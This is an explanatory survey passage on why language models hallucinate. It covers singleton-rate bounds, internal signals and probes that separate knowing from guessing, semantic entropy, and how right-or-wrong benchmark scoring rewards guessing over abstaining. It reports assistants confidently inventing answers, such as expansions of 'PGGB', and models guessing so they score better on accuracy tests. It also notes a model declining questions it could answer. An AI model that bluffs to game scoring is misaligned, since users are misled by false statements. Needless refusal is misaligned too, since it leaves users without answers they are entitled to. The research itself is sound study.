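For arbitrary facts, the minimum error rate depends on how often questions come up that the training text doesn't answer. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Good–Turing estimation, a method that goes back to Alan Turing, gives a good estimate.

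Suppose a birdwatcher lists 100 sightings, and 20 are of species that appear only once. If you cross out one sighting at random, there is a 20% chance that its species no longer appears on the list. The next sighting is in much the same position as the one you crossed out, so the chance that it will be a new species is also about 20%.

Kalai and colleagues apply this estimate to questions. A singleton is a question that the training text answers exactly once, and the singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples, N. Kalai and Vempala used the same idea in 2024, under the name "monofacts".

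To connect the estimate to Theorem 1, the proof uses the fact that a model's weights can't depend on birthdays that were not in its training text. You can therefore imagine that somebody picks the birthdays of all the missing people at random after training has finished. Whatever the model has learned, its answers to "Is it valid?" about those people will be no better than coin tosses on average. This makes err_iiv at least about half the probability of meeting a question that the training text doesn't answer, and the 2 in Theorem 1 cancels the half. The result is Theorem 3, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

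err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The proof also gives a simple calibrated model whose error rate is close to the minimum error rate. It memorises every answer in the training text and guesses evenly among the possible answers to any other question. The results below use a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0.

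| Training examples (N) | (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | Minimum error rate for any calibrated model | Upper limit for the memorising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 thousand | 0.329 | None | 0.24 |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

The theorem guarantees nothing with 100,000 examples, but with enough data the minimum error rate it guarantees comes close to the singleton rate. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is easy to misread, because the singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. If a text mentions 20 people's birthdays once each and 8 people's birthdays ten times each, the singleton rate is 20 out of 100 mentions, although 20 of the 28 people appear only once. The error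 rate likewise assumes that questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text, so someone who asks mostly about obscure people would see more errors.

A model can also get the singletons right. The memorising model, for example, answers all of them correctly. It makes errors about people whose birthdays never appear in the training data, and the singletons only help to estimate how often those people come up.

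Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't remove the problem. "I don't know Zdan's birthday" describes a gap in the writer's knowledge, not the model's. The memorising model abstains on each question as often as the writers did, whether or not its training text contains the answer. To avoid errors, it would have to abstain on exactly the questions that text doesn't answer, and fitting the text doesn't teach it to do that.

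The theorem assumes that the answers follow no pattern and that each fact can be stated in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when a fact can be stated in several ways. A pattern would reduce errors, because the model could then do better than chance on questions it hasn't seen. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) points out that Kalai and Vempala's version allows almost no scientific discovery, because it treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. In the paper's experiments on materials and gene regulation, models trained on data with more singletons made more correct discoveries. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a version of the 2024 bound with weaker assumptions guarantees nothing once the training text is large enough, though the paper then strengthens the claim that some hallucination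 must occur.

### Testing the relationship

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the 2024 bound in models small enough to control completely. Miao and Kearns trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on lists that each gave an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the singleton rate by changing how often each fact was repeated. As that rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The false share could stay below the singleton rate without violating the bound because miscalibration also increased.

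Miao and Kearns then deliberately miscalibrated the models by giving extra weight to a few training examples. In some cases, doing this for about 6% of the examples halved the rate of false statements. The model became overconfident about those facts and repeated them more often, so it made fewer guesses. Like the generators that avoid errors by giving up breadth, it gained accuracy partly by producing less variety.

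They also trained four transformers on invented biographies. In T5-small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut false statements by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, and only repetition at the start reduced them, by 8% to 10%. The researchers had no explanation beyond a probable difference in architecture. T5-small's accuracy when asked for particular facts stayed about the same after the repetition, while a model without it kept improving. These results support the relationship between singletons and false statements, but the models were tiny by current standards and the facts had a very regular form.

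Another experiment confirms that miscalibration alone doesn't reduce hallucination. Differentially private training adds random noise so that a model retains less about each example. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that more noise led to more hallucination, but giving extra weight to known facts reduced it modestly and unevenly. Both methods disturb calibration, but the noise can move probability towards statements the model has never seen, while the extra weight moves it towards facts from the training text.

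### Errors that rare facts don't explain

The bound is low or zero for facts that appear many times, so it doesn't explain why a base model would get them wrong. Country capitals appear often, and models rarely miss them. Books and articles should be similar, because authors and publishers mention them in many places, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from the model itself. A neural network stores titles in the same weights as everything else, and it is less reliable than a database of the same titles. Kalai and Vempala take this as a reason to let a model consult a database, even one built entirely from its own training text.

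The miscounted Ds in "DEEPSEEK" also come from a poor model rather than a missing fact. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found one D. Theorem 1 applies to these errors too, because a model that represents a subject badly will also answer "Is it valid?" badly. Kalai and colleagues prove that the trigram model that can't distinguish "her mind" from "his mind" has an error rate of at least one half, assuming that the two openings are equally common.

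False training text is a third cause, which the theorems leave out by assuming that every training example is valid. Even a well-calibrated base model may repeat the myth that people use only 10% of their brains. Removing false text would reduce such myths but leave the minimum error rate for birthdays unchanged. The preprint adds two more causes: questions unlike anything in the training text, and problems too hard to compute, such as decrypting a message without the key.

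A guess about an unseen birthday and a repeated myth can both fit the training text well. A wrong letter count usually doesn't, because a better model could have predicted the right count from the same text. Calibration therefore explains why some false statements meet a base model's design standard, but it doesn't account for all hallucinations.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make the much broader claim that no possible language model can avoid hallucination. They use a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor used to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others.

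We can list and number all the models, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and number all the possible questions. We then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than the answers of models 1 and 2, and so on. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every later question, and every other model is also wrong on infinitely many questions. No amount of training helps, because each later stage is also on the list.

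The proof is valid, but it has little bearing on birthdays. Its correct answers are constructed specifically to contradict the models, whereas Mia Holdner's birthday doesn't depend on any model's output. Its definition also counts a model as hallucinating if it fails to give the one correct output to even one question, so "I don't know" is usually a hallucination. And because the argument applies to any computer program, it can't explain why language models get capitals right and obscure birthdays wrong.

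Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but argue that it has no practical importance. Infinitely many questions can have a very small total probability. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many, but users would see it fail only about once in a million questions.

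Suzuki and colleagues prove that enough good training data can make the probability of hallucination as small as you like, whatever the correct answers are. Their proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer it has seen and returns an empty string for anything else. The program needs an enormous amount of data. An alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, and the program must have seen nearly every one that people are likely to ask about. They don't recommend building it, but the proof shows that when real models hallucinate, the cause must be the data or the algorithm rather than the diagonal argument.

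This doesn't contradict Kalai and Vempala's result, since a training text that answers nearly every question would have a very low singleton rate. The practical disagreement is about whether any real text answers nearly that many. Kalai and Vempala note that in many large collections a constant share of entities appears exactly once, even as the collection grows, and that public meeting notes and similar documents are full of facts that nobody repeats. The singleton rate could still fall, because it is a share of mentions rather than of distinct entities, but new people and events keep adding facts that no existing text contains.

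Kalai and colleagues answer the claim of inevitability more simply, with the example of a program that has a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It could answer what these cover and say "I don't know" to everything else, so it would never hallucinate, though it would predict text very poorly. In their preprint, they therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and then only for those that are close to calibrated and lack some of the facts. Presenting the work in a December 2025 talk, Vempala said that final training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. Kalai and colleagues attribute its persistence in assistants largely to tests that reward guessing.

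For the same reason, the *Nature* paper says that models after final training "should be poorly calibrated". Calibration here is measured by δ, which compares a model's output with the text that people write, so this is not a recommendation of overconfidence. An assistant that says "I don't know" whenever it hasn't learned a birthday departs from that text, because biographies state birthdays. It can still be calibrated in the more familiar sense if the answers in which it reports 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

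Even calibration in that second sense doesn't prevent false statements. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that answers every question wrongly but reports 0% confidence each time has no calibration error. A model that is always right but reports 0% confidence each time has the largest possible calibration error, even though it never hallucinates.

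## Signals inside the model that separate knowing from guessing

A model's guess at Mia Holdner's birthday reads just like its correct statement of Einstein's. The same process produces both, but the model spreads its probability over many dates for Holdner and puts nearly all of it on March 14 for Einstein. This difference is easy to see when the answer is a single date. Most answers are longer, though, and a useful signal has to separate right answers from wrong ones across many kinds of questions.

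Researchers usually score such a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Chance gives 0.5, and a perfect signal gives 1. AUROC can also measure how well a signal separates any other two groups, such as famous names and invented ones.

### Asking the model

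The simplest approach is to ask the model whether its answer is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), using models with up to 52 billion weights. They showed a model its own answer to a question, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability the model gave to "true" as its confidence. This confidence was reasonably well calibrated when the prompt included some worked examples. It separated right from wrong short answers better when the prompt also included several other answers the model had generated for the same question.

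They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were correct, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 0.864. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised the prediction to 78%, although this training had included no such articles.

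A prediction like this might only measure how hard a question is for anyone. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models with different pre-training text, using questions that only one of them answered correctly. On average, each model's prediction was about six percentage points higher for questions only it got right than for questions only the other got right. The predictions therefore contained some information about the particular model, but not much.

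A model's report of what it knows can also conflict with its answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly identified lignite as the brown, fibrous type of coal but said it didn't know the answer when asked whether it did. The paper describes training that makes the two responses consistent.

### A familiar name without the facts

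In 2025, researchers traced part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, answers or declines a question. They broke the model's internal activity into features, each of which responds to something recognisable, such as sports or unfamiliar names.

One example used the name Michael Batkin, which the model did not recognise. Outside the chat format, the model behaved like a base model and completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with the word "pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and did not name one.

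The trace suggested that the model declines to answer by default. A group of features that promote declining became active whenever the text was formatted as a chat, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened that group. Features for sports promoted naming a sport, but more weakly. In a question about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names and known answers suppressed the group that promotes declining, and the model answered "Basketball".

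The researchers then changed the features directly. When they switched on the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess, instead of declining to answer. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes expressed uncertainty. But switching on the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the changes had to be large to have any effect, so the trace probably captures only part of the mechanism.

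The features for familiar names offer an explanation for some hallucinations. When a user asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. The features were less active than for Jordan, but they still suppressed declining even though the model didn't have the answer. When the researchers weakened them enough, the model declined. When asked about a less famous researcher, the model said without any intervention that it couldn't name a paper. Recognising a person and having the requested fact usually go together in the training text, but a model can recognise an author well after learning few of the author's titles.

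Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured the same gap in four Polish models called Bielik, with 1.5 billion to 11 billion weights. The test covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure names and 42 invented Polish-looking names in each category. Before the model began its answer, Brzezinka measured how widely activity was spread across its internal units. This measure separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 or more in every category, even in the smallest model.

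Yet that smallest model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts, and the largest did so for only 19. (Under more lenient marking, which forgave harmless omissions and answers cut off by the length limit, the counts were 6 and 33.) Many errors were invented achievements, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Within the famous group, the spread of activity predicted poorly which answers were wrong. A system could use it to send questions about unfamiliar people to a search engine, but it would not catch errors like the one about Lewandowski.

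### A signal to abstain that comes too late

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers. They studied ten models from five families, with 3 billion to 14 billion weights, on questions from three collections. Some questions had no definite answer, and others came with a passage or set of documents that lacked the information needed to answer them.

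Just before the model began to write, they took its highest score for a token that would start an answer and its highest score for a token that would start an admission such as "I don't know". The difference is the margin:

margin = best answering score − best abstaining score

A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer, and the margin's sign matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, so the models contained a good deal of information about which were which. But the margin was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions on average, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

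To find the parts responsible, the researchers attached a dial to each attention head, which brings in information from other tokens, and to each of the blocks that process the results. An algorithm set the dials to raise the margin for answerable questions and lower it for unanswerable ones. The researchers then repeated this twice, adding pressure to turn every dial up the first time and down the second. Most dials moved with the pressure, but in the typical model about 5% did not. A dial that stayed up despite downward pressure marked a part that promotes answering, and one that stayed down despite upward pressure marked a part that promotes abstaining.

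The parts that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers. Those that promote abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the effect of the earlier ones. Strengthening the answering parts tenfold nearly eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but even strengthening the abstaining parts a thousandfold did not stop the models from answering some unanswerable questions. However, switching off the answering parts made the models answer more often. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these parts also help to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions.

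A small classifier trained on the outputs of these parts made the right choice between answering and abstaining 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than the margin did. It also reduced unnecessary abstentions from 32% to 13%. On two collections it had not been trained on, the average gain was 6.9 points. The individual parts therefore carry useful information that disappears when the model adds their contributions together.

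These models seem to work in the opposite order to Claude 3.5 Haiku, where declining came first and recognition suppressed it. The two studies used different methods and questions, so both descriptions may be right. Nguyen and colleagues also left out wrong answers to questions that have an answer, such as when Holdner's birthday is.

### Drawing the answer again

Another approach needs no access to the model's internals. If an answer is a guess, the model will probably give a different one next time, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it gave three birthdays for Adam Kalai. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures this variation. The paper defines a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with the random draw. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib,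 a model sometimes gave the right form of a protein and sometimes the wrong one.

Different wordings complicate the comparison. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings but the same answer to a question about the capital of France. The method therefore has three steps. The software draws ten answers to the question. A language model then checks whether pairs of answers imply each other, and the software groups those that do. Finally, the software computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how evenly the answers are divided among them:

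semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × log P(c)

P(c) is the probability of group c. The full version calculates it from token probabilities. A simpler version, which performed about as well, uses the share of answers in that group.

Suppose you ask where a novelist was born, and eight answers mean Leeds, one means York and one means Hull. The semantic entropy is

−(0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.1 × log 0.1 + 0.1 × log 0.1) ≈ 0.64

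in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If all ten answers name different towns, each group has a probability of 0.1 and the entropy is log 10, or about 2.30. If all ten mean Leeds, it is 0. A developer can choose a threshold and have the assistant abstain, or search for a source, whenever the entropy is higher.

The grouping can go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method counted these as two different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

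Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. To test longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people, split them into 150 claims and turned each claim into questions that the model answered afresh. Semantic entropy again did better than asking the model directly.

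Later results vary widely with the task. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, semantic entropy averaged only about 0.53, against 0.864 for their classifier. That comparison puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage, because a model can give the same answer ten times to a question that has no definite answer. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy alone on its own test and 0.825 for a detector that combines it with 30 other measurements, including whether the answer changes when someone rephrases the question. Semantic entropy scored higher on the Bielik models' answers about athletes, reaching 0.78 to 0.87 at telling right from wrong with only five answers per question. The spread of internal activity did poorly on that task, but it was better at recognising invented names and required no repeated answers.

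### Detectors that look better than they are

Many newer detectors are probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers and labels marking its answers right or wrong. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 for a probe that reads a single layer, while detectors based on repeated sampling reached at most 0.541.

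Scores this high may be misleading. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detection methods on six test sets and found that four of the sets put both the correct and the false answer into the prompt, so a detector can score well by picking up differences in wording. On HaluEval, one of the sets that Aiersilan used, a simple comparison of the words in the two answers scored 0.98 without using the model.

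Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that two types of probe averaged about 0.88 across twelve models on HaluBench, where models write their own answers. Methods that use no labelled examples stayed near chance. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers are faithful to supplied documents, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Probes therefore outperform semantic entropy in some settings, but no detector yet works in every setting.

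Probes and similar predictors also depend on what they trained on. Kadavath and colleagues tested predictions of whether the model would answer correctly after training them on trivia alone and after training them on four tasks:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
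| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but hardly at all to completing stories. Wording can also matter. In one Bielik model, a probe trained on questions about cities, which began with "What is", scored only 0.637 on questions about athletes, which began with "Who is". When Brzezinka used the same wording for cities and writers, probes trained on writers worked almost perfectly on cities, but probes trained on cities still did less well on writers. Semantic entropy avoids this problem because it needs no labelled examples.

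### Wrong in the same way every time

Repeated sampling can't detect an error that the model always makes. If a model states the myth that people use only 10% of their brains in all ten answers, the semantic entropy is 0. Farquhar acknowledged this when the University of Oxford (2024) announced the work, and added that the most dangerous failures come when a system is confident and systematic.

Rephrasing the question may expose some of these errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separates wrong answers that become right under another wording from those that persist under every wording. (Confusingly, it calls the persistent ones confabulations, the reverse of Farquhar's usage.)

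Looking inside the model may not help with persistent errors either. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that internal signals mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether the result is true. A model that has learned almost nothing about a woman called Brenda Johnston may guess that she was born in Portland. The same model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because its training text mentions the two together so often. That association also produces true sentences about his career there.

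To sort errors into these two types, they blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the point where the answer begins. If this changed the model's probabilities more than it did on average for correct answers, they classed the error as built on an association. In Llama-3-8B, 1,406 of 8,787 errors were of this type. They then tested how well several signals separated each type of error from correct answers:

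| Signal in Llama-3-8B | Guesses without an association | Errors built on an association |
|---|---|---|
| Internal state where the answer begins | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The low score for attention is partly a result of the sorting method, which selects errors in which information from the name mattered a lot. The method explains the other scores less directly, and further interventions on the internal states gave similar results. After being trained to decline, the model declined on 82% of new guesses without an association but on only 33% of errors based on one.

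Cheang and colleagues found that errors built on associations are more common for popular subjects, which people presumably ask about more. But even among the most popular subjects, guesses without an association made up 34% of answers, compared with 14% for errors built on associations. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) find in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* that evidence of truth inside a model comes partly from the link between question and answer and partly from the answer itself, which is a reason to keep looking for better signals.

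### Information that training leaves unused

These results partly support the claim that language models are indifferent to truth, because the clearest signals follow familiarity and recall. But a model doesn't treat every output alike internally. Farquhar and colleagues write that language models "just don't know they know what they don't know". When a model writes a confident biography of an invented athlete, it seems to have information that the name is unfamiliar but not use it. This resembles a student bluffing about an unread book, except that the student is aware of not having read it.

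Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer even though part of the right one is present inside it. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, examined wrong answers from eight models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. In a substantial share of cases, they could read the first token of the correct answer from the model's middle layers, where it stood out from the answers to similar questions. But another token had the highest score at the end. When they raised the correct token's support to the level typical of successful answers, most of the models chose it in the majority of these failures. Most of the full answers were still wrong, so a readable first token doesn't mean the model had the whole fact.

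Pre-training does little to teach a model to say it doesn't know when its internal signals mark something as unfamiliar, because guessing usually gives a lower loss. Final training has to connect those signals to abstaining, and developers do this to very different degrees. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about athletes from the four Bielik models. Two-thirds of the answers were about obscure or invented people, but in total the models declined only twice and hedged once.

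The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which might have discouraged the Bielik models from declining. But given the same prompts, Gemma-4-12B, a Google model similar in size to the largest Bielik, declined all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 28 of the 42 obscure ones. It also declined all five times for 7 of the 42 famous athletes, some of whom may be less familiar to a model that wasn't built mainly for Polish.

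## Abstention: how scoring rewards or discourages guessing

Abstention means declining to answer, as Gemma-4-12B did when asked about many of the obscure athletes. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still hallucinate after final training partly because the tests developers use to compare them discourage abstention.

In November 2025, three assistants were asked what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund whose initials don't match. All three were wrong, and none admitted ignorance or asked where the user had seen the letters.

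### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. A right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p points on average, so guessing beats abstaining on average whenever p is above zero.

Suppose a test asks a model for the birthdays of 1,000 people it knows nothing about, like Mia Holdner. If the model guesses every time, it will get about 3 right and make about 997 false statements. If it abstains every time, it will make no false statements but get a lower score.

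Kalai and colleagues prove that right-or-wrong marking favors guessing over abstaining on any question, whatever the model believes about the answer. One of the plausible answers must be right, so at least one has some chance of earning the point. The incentive remains for better models because some answers will always be unavailable, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public.

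A test can change the incentive by taking away L points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − L × (1 − p)

and this is above zero only if p is greater than the threshold

t = L / (1 + L)

A model that is 60% sure of an answer should give it if the penalty is 1, because the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the penalty is 3, the expected score is 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, and the model should abstain.

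| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Threshold (t) | Expected score when 60% sure | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

(The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint.)

A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a model that is 60% sure scores higher by abstaining, because answering earns only 0.6 on average. Penalising errors is an old idea that many exams for people use, and in 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow published a rule for when a recognition system should decline to decide.

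The right penalty for a mistake depends on how much harm it does. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranked a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. It gave no numbers, so its ranking fits any penalty above zero.

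### What popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten tests behind four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common right-or-wrong marking is. The tests covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and following instructions. Two of the best known, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, are multiple-choice exams with no "I don't know" option. SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing real software problems, gives a faulty fix the same score as an admission of uncertainty.

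Only one of the ten, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Its markers give replies to real users' requests a score out of 10. They are instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in any meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply containing a hallucination.

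Some tests outside those ten reward abstention. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes a question about a Christian and a Muslim who both fled the scene of a bombing. The correct answer to who probably planted the bomb is that nobody can tell. But Kalai and colleagues argue that a few specialised tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

A test can influence a model even if developers never train on it, because they compare scores when they choose training data, designs and methods. A change that makes a model guess more will often look like an improvement. This explanation is plausible, but the survey shows only how the tests assign marks and doesn't measure how much of any model's guessing the tests cause.

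SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, shows how accuracy can favour the less reliable model. One question is about the years in which the Mexican politician Santa Anna was vice president. The marking separates wrong answers from abstentions, but reports often lead with accuracy, which the test's creators did not intend. Kalai and colleagues gave the questions to two small OpenAI models, first without instructions and then telling them to make their best guess. The percentages below are shares of all the questions.

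| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Make a best guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Make a best guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made nearly four times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o4-mini would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

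When told to guess, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini on accuracy, so its earlier deficit came from abstaining. Only about one in ten of the extra guesses was correct (about 6 right and 56 wrong per 100 questions), so GPT-5-mini had been abstaining mainly on questions it couldn't answer.

### Telling the model the penalty

A model can't adjust to a penalty for wrong answers if the penalty isn't announced. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which include the scoring rule with the question. Under one possible rule, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If wrong answers aren't penalized, the prompt includes an instruction to make a best guess. Students also adjust when they know how an exam treats wrong answers.

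They tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. In February 2026, they gave all the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a simple consistency check with three steps:

1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model judges whether the two answers agree.
3. If they agree, the software returns the first answer, and otherwise it returns "I don't know".

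Each cell below gives the average score per question without the check, then with it.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
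| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered ordinary accuracy (the first column) for every model, but it also removed many errors. The share of wrong answers, which is the first column minus the second, fell from 28% to 9% of questions for Gemini 3 Pro and from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the check, even though it cut errors by about two-thirds.

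When the prompt stated the rule, the check raised every model's score, with or without a penalty. The no-penalty result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers used a different check there. Abstaining has no benefit when wrong answers aren't penalized, so the model instead picked the better of its two answers. A developer could use that version on an ordinary accuracy test too. The second column also shows that the original check is worthwhile with a penalty, even one the prompt doesn't mention.

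Stating the rule changed how the models answered. With a penalty of 1 and before any check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the prompt omitted the penalty and 0.18 when the prompt included it. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt told it to guess, so it had been declining some questions it could answer.

In all but one case, a higher stated threshold made the models abstain more, but they still answered too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so a program that always says "I don't know" would have beaten them.

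Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics also have limits as a test of everyday behaviour. People rarely tell an assistant how sure it should be before answering, so it has to judge the stakes from the question. Marking every response as right, wrong or an abstention also ignores degrees of doubt. An assistant that knows only the season of someone's birthday could truthfully say "sometime in autumn", which is more useful than "I don't know" and safer than "September 30".

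### An unintended result of the scoring

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not a built-in flaw of language models but a side effect, which nobody intended, of what training optimises and what tests reward. Their account and the view that hallucinations are not malfunctions both trace false statements to a system doing what its developers rewarded, but the two differ on what counts as an error.

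When a test marks answers only as right or wrong, a model that doesn't know a birthday scores best by guessing, but a false date is still an error by the test's standard. A student who guesses on an exam without negative marking is in the same position. During pre-training, by contrast, a false date can fit the text as well as the true one.

A developer who selects models by accuracy has therefore only partly brought truth into the standard, because true answers score higher than false ones but false answers score no lower than abstentions. The premise that false answers can meet the standard as well as true ones no longer holds for such an assistant, but the scoring still encourages it to produce false answers.

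The two accounts also differ on how easily hallucination could be reduced. "By design" can suggest that developers would have to replace the technology. If scoring is the cause, changing it should help, and the consistency check shows that existing models can make far fewer errors with some loss of accuracy. Changing how assistants are scored wouldn't affect base models, which guess because they are trained to fit text in which people state facts.

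### Whether models follow a stated threshold

A model that abstains more when its prompt includes a scoring rule may be responding to the mention of abstaining rather than to the rule. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated these effects by testing twelve versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion weights each, from different stages of final training. The prompts stated various thresholds in Kalai and colleagues' wording. Some added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average share of 500 trivia questions on which the models abstained.

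| Prompt | No threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

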